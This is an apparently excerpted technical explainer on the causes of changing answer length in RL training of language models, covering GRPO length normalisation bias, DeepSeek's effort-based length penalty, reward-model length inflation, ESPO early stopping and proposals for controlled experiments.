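The length of a model's answers can change during training for reasons unrelated to timeouts, caps or old data. The loss formula can favour some lengths over others, the reward may penalise the model for using more tokens, and a scorer can rate long answers above better ones. Different causes also occur together. DeepSeek's developers try to stop short rollouts from making up too much of their early batches, but the reward in the same training system is designed to discourage long reasoning. If answers got shorter, a graph of their length couldn't show which of these was responsible.

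### Dividing each answer by its length

The original form of GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. Leaving out importance ratios, the update from a group of $G$ answers is

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

The update for each token in answer $i$ is therefore weighted by $\hat A_i/|y_i|$. If a group contains one answer of 1,000 tokens and one of 4,000, each token of the shorter answer gets four times as much reinforcement when both are right, and four times the penalty when both are wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this makes right answers shorter and wrong answers longer.

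The model doesn't know in advance whether an answer will be right, so the net effect depends on how well it can tell. Suppose that partway through an answer its chance of success is $q$, and that it can finish with a total of $S$ tokens or a larger total of $L$ without changing that chance. With a baseline of $b$, the average push towards the longer finish is

$$(q-b)\left(\frac1L-\frac1S\right)$$

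The second factor is negative, so the push favours the longer finish when $q$ is below the baseline and the shorter finish when $q$ is above it. If the model has no information about whether it is succeeding, $q$ equals the baseline and the push is zero. If the model can detect that it is failing, $q$ is below the baseline and the model learns to keep writing. Without the division by length, the push would be zero in every case.

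When long reasoning really does work better, dividing by length weakens the push towards it but doesn't remove it. In the earlier 50%/70% example, suppose the short approach takes 1,000 tokens and the long one 4,000. If a short answer has a weight of 1 and a long one 0.25, the push towards the long approach falls from 0.20 to 0.125.

DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token in a group the same weight. A little of the bias remains because the total includes the answer's own length. In a group of eight where the other seven answers average 2,500 tokens, each token in the eighth answer counts 1.16 times as much if that answer is 1,000 tokens long as it would if the answer were 4,000 tokens long, instead of four times as much. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed, divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length, which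 removes the bias completely.

PPO's formula doesn't divide by length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it does no harm because every sequence has the same length. Readers therefore can't tell from an algorithm's name whether a run had this bias.

### Training without the division

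Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Answers grew longer with both methods as reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after reward gains slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, with no loss in reasoning performance. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

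Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, tracked the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With GRPO, right answers became only slightly longer, while wrong ones shrank at first and then grew substantially. When they trained only on right answers, both kinds stayed about the same length. They attribute the growth to the bias rather than to better reasoning.

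The pattern fits the derivation, but it also fits other explanations. As accuracy rises, more of the remaining wrong answers come from hard puzzles, which may take longer attempts anyway. Training only on right answers also removes every penalty, not just the uneven ones, and the model trained this way solved only 54% of the test puzzles, compared with 71% for GRPO. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about very long reasoning.

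Dividing by each answer's length can matter only when answers to the same prompt differ in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares two models. In a 1.7-billion-parameter base model, the standard deviation of answer length within a prompt was 1.10 times the mean. Dividing by length made training unstable and left wrong answers much longer than right ones. In a model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model, the ratio was 0.45, and training was stable.

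Repeating an experiment without GRPO's division by answer length can show whether a result depends on it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone. The division would bias the first towards short answers and the second towards long ones, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the unbiased loss. The performance trends stayed the same, so the bias hadn't caused them.

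### When designers set the price of a token

A model may also reason briefly because its designers wanted it to. The training method in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* puts an effort level $b$ from 1 to 100 in the prompt and adds a penalty to the reward:

$$r^{\text{len}}=-\min\left\{C_{\max},\;k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\},\qquad k(b)=k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

The penalty grows with $\ell$, the count of tokens the model spends on reasoning, measured against a fixed length $L_{\text{norm}}$, and it can never exceed $C_{\max}$. The penalty per token is $k_0/L_{\text{norm}}$ at $b_{\min}$, the lowest effort level used in training, and $\tau$ sets how fast it falls as effort rises. The trainer compares an answer only with others written for the same prompt at the same effort.

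DeepSeek's developers explain the exponential with a simple model. It assumes that the gain in the chance of solving a problem from one more token shrinks with the answer's length $\ell$, in proportion to $e^{-\ell/s}$. The best length is where that gain equals the penalty for one more token. Raising the effort by $\tau$ divides the penalty by $e$, which increases the best length by $s$ tokens, so length should rise linearly with effort. The developers present this as an approximation, not a prediction of measured lengths.

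Raising effort from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The gain was much larger on MathArena Apex, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% and the average answer grew from 29,100 tokens to 86,100. DeepSeek's public service offers effort levels of 50, 75 and 100, so a user who finds that the model finishes early may have chosen the lowest level.

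An effort setting can also help to reveal a shortcut. High-effort answers are the longest, so timeouts and age limits would remove them most often. If removing these answers taught the model to be brief, answer length would increase less with effort than in a matched run where none were removed.

### Length that earns nothing

Training can also lengthen answers without making them better. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) call this length inflation in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. When the score comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences, the policy can exploit that network's tendency to score long answers higher. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model on one chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. On a second chat benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 while its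 score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

Their remedy, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat R_i=R_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the answer's length and $\bar\ell$ the group's average. With their setting of $\alpha=0.33$, a right answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores zero at any length. If the trainer subtracted a length penalty instead, a wrong answer could raise its score by being short. In their tests of subtracted penalties, the model quickly learned to write short answers and its task reward fell, whatever the penalty's strength.

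They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a checker. The table gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 52.4%, 13,213 | 92.1%, 3,994 |
| GRPO | 57.1%, 11,079 | 92.1%, 5,006 |
| GR³ | 60.1%, 7,923 | 94.0%, 1,764 |

GRPO made answers shorter on the hard test and longer on the easy one, and one average over both would have hidden this. The extra 1,000 tokens on MATH500 brought no gain in accuracy. The division by length may not explain them either, because the GRPO formula that Li, Lou and colleagues give doesn't contain it. (Their code could still differ from the formula, as in the PPO implementations.)

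A separate comparison, after 800 updates, included a rule that gave no credit to answers over a fixed length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.0% for plain GRPO, 34.8% with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and 32.5% with a limit of 4,000. On MATH500, accuracy under both limits was within a point of GRPO's. GR³ reached 44.0% on AIME 2024 with an average of 8,760 tokens, not far above the average of 6,684 under the 8,000-token limit. GR³ judges each answer against others to the same problem, so it allows longer answers to hard problems. This probably matters more here than the difference in average length.

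### Shorter is sometimes better

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length* directly tests how accuracy depends on length. The researchers trained three models with length penalties of different kinds and strengths, producing many versions of each with different average answer lengths. Accuracy usually rose with length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, but 19.5% when trained without a penalty, with answers averaging over 12,000 tokens. The researchers checked one model further and found the same pattern when they compared runs after equal computing time and when they doubled the limit on test answers to 64,000 tokens.

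The models that gave longer answers could still find the right one. The researchers sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was right. This measure, mode accuracy, kept rising with length even where the accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. With longer reasoning, individual answers differed from the most common one more often.

For two of the three models, accuracy had no such peak on AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics tests. Across the range of lengths, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 13.3% to 21.5% and the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 27.4% to 35.6%. A shortcut that shortens answers could therefore raise the score on a moderately hard test, lower it on a harder one, and reduce mode accuracy on both. An evaluation with one benchmark and one accuracy figure would miss most of these effects.

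### Two misleading length curves

The same study appears to provide direct evidence that old data shortens reasoning. In early trials with the 1.7-billion-parameter base model, the researchers collected answers to 512 prompts at a time and split them into 16 updates, so the later updates used slightly old data. Answers began to shorten and accuracy fell. When the researchers switched to one update per batch of 64 prompts, answers kept getting longer and accuracy stayed stable.

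However, the switch also doubled the number of prompts in each update. In the failing run, the gap between the training and inference engines' probabilities had grown substantially, so the shorter answers may have resulted from unstable training. The shortening could be attributed to staleness only if it appeared in a run that was otherwise stable.

They also tried to shorten answers by training on only the eight shortest of every 16. The method seemed to work at first, but the software was averaging the length of only the answers that were kept. Later in training, answers became longer than in the run without the filter. The researchers suggest that the filter had discarded long wrong answers, which the model needed to be penalised for. The answers logged as training data can therefore be short while the model is learning to write long ones.

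### ESPO and its random control

ESPO, the early-stopping method described earlier, comes with the kind of control that other shortcuts lack. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ESPO*, calculate a regret for each token:

$$g_t=\log\frac{\max_v\,\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is the token that the model chose and $v$ ranges over all possible tokens. The regret is zero if the model chose its most likely token and large if it chose an unlikely one. The method standardises these values, smooths them over roughly the last ten tokens, and stops the rollout when the result is too high for the critic's estimate of success. A promising rollout can deviate more before it stops. Each stopped rollout gets a reward of −1.

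The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for a 7-billion-parameter model and the average length of its training rollouts.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | – |
| PPO, no early stopping | 45.3% | 4,189 |
| ESPO | 46.3% | 3,278 |
| Random stops at the same rate | 42.4% | 3,342 |

Stopping rollouts at random lowered the score by about three points compared with ordinary PPO, and ESPO's way of choosing which ones to stop more than recovered the loss. Without the random control, comparing ESPO with PPO would show only that the whole method did no harm. Li, Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs, so ESPO's one-point lead over PPO could be chance, but its lead of nearly four points over the random control is more convincing.

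Stopping answers at random can still affect long answers more than short ones. Suppose half the answers have 1,000 tokens and half have 4,000. A rule that has the same chance of stopping an answer at every token, and stops a quarter of all answers, would stop about 11% of the short ones and 39% of the long ones. Li, Zhou and colleagues matched the rate of stopping but don't describe how the random rule picked the moment, so their control may also have penalized long answers.

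To see how many stopped rollouts would have succeeded, they also let some continue past the point where ESPO would have stopped them, and left the extra tokens out of the update. The paper describes the resulting figure of 2.7% both as a share of all rollouts and as a share of those that would have been right. ESPO's target is to stop a quarter of rollouts, so if the figure is a share of all rollouts, about 11% of the stopped ones would have succeeded. If it is a share of those that would have been right, and half of all rollouts would have been, then about 5% of the stopped ones would have succeeded.

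The continued rollouts also show how long the model would have written without interruption. Their average length stayed close to the average under ordinary PPO throughout training, so early stopping didn't teach the model to write less. This measurement and the 2.7% come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a cap of 8,192 tokens, and results could differ on longer tasks.

### A random control for other shortcuts

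Similar experiments could test timeouts, age limits and cancelled stragglers. Each would need three runs from the same starting model: one with the shortcut, one without it, and one that lets every rollout finish and then loses as many at random as the shortcut run lost. Choosing at random after the rollouts have ended keeps the choice from depending on length. The trainer must treat lost rollouts the same way in both runs that lose them, whether it drops them, masks them or scores them as failures.

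In the 50%/70% example, the shortcut loses 40% of the long runs, which is 20% of all runs, so the random control loses 20% of each kind. Without losses, the push towards the long approach is 0.20.

| Treatment of lost runs | Push with the shortcut | Push with random losses |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, baseline from survivors | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Failures in the baseline, then masked | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Failures throughout | −0.08 | 0.16 |

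When the trainer drops lost runs, nearly all the weakening comes from having less data, but when it counts them as failures, most of the harm comes from the selection of long runs. An experiment that compared the shortcut only with training that loses no runs couldn't separate these two causes.

A test of an age limit on training data should also keep the product of staleness and learning rate the same in every run. The experiments on collapse showed that the two act together, so runs with different products may differ only because one is closer to collapse. If one arrangement has an average staleness of four and the other of eight, the second should use half the learning rate and about twice as many updates. Separate runs can then vary the product to measure the effect of staleness itself.

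An experimenter can test whether it matters that long answers are older by training on stored rollouts and controlling the delay between generation and training. One run would give every rollout the same delay, and the other would make the delay proportional to length, with the same average over tokens. If only the second run changed how long the model reasons, the link between age and length would be the likely cause.

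### What to log and how to evaluate

The system should log every rollout's task, effort setting and model version when it starts, and its length, result and reason for stopping when it ends. It should also log whether the trainer used the rollout and how much of its weight remained after masking and clipping. Researchers can then calculate the share of rollouts retained at each length within each task. Comparing only the averages of launched and retained rollouts would not separate the loss of long answers from the loss of slow tasks.

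The final length of a rollout that hits a limit is unknown, so the system should continue a random sample of the cut-off rollouts to the end. The same version of the model has to finish them, and they have to stay out of training. If a cap cuts off one rollout in ten, continuing a twentieth of the cut-off rollouts means continuing one in 200 of all rollouts. With 400 continued rollouts, the estimated share that would have succeeded has a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. Some will never end, so this sample also needs a limit, perhaps four times the training cap.

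Researchers should then test the finished models on the same tasks at the same effort setting, with no cap short of their full context and no mention of a limit in the prompt. Comparing lengths separately on problems that both models solve and problems that neither solves avoids the confusion in the Countdown results. If the division by length is the cause, wrong answers should be longer than in a run without it. Pressure from a training cap should also shorten right answers, especially those that would have come close to the cap.

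Each run needs repeating. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length*, one run with a length penalty failed, and a second with identical settings finished normally. The computing time each method takes to reach a given accuracy also needs measuring. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 had reported gains both in how efficiently they produced rollouts and in how much rollout work the model needed to learn.

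An effort setting like DeepSeek's allows one more test. If a model trained with the shortcut gives short answers at the usual setting but matches the other models at high effort, the shortcut has changed its usual answer length but not its ability. If it still does worse on hard problems even when its answers are just as long, it has probably missed something the lost rollouts would have taught it.
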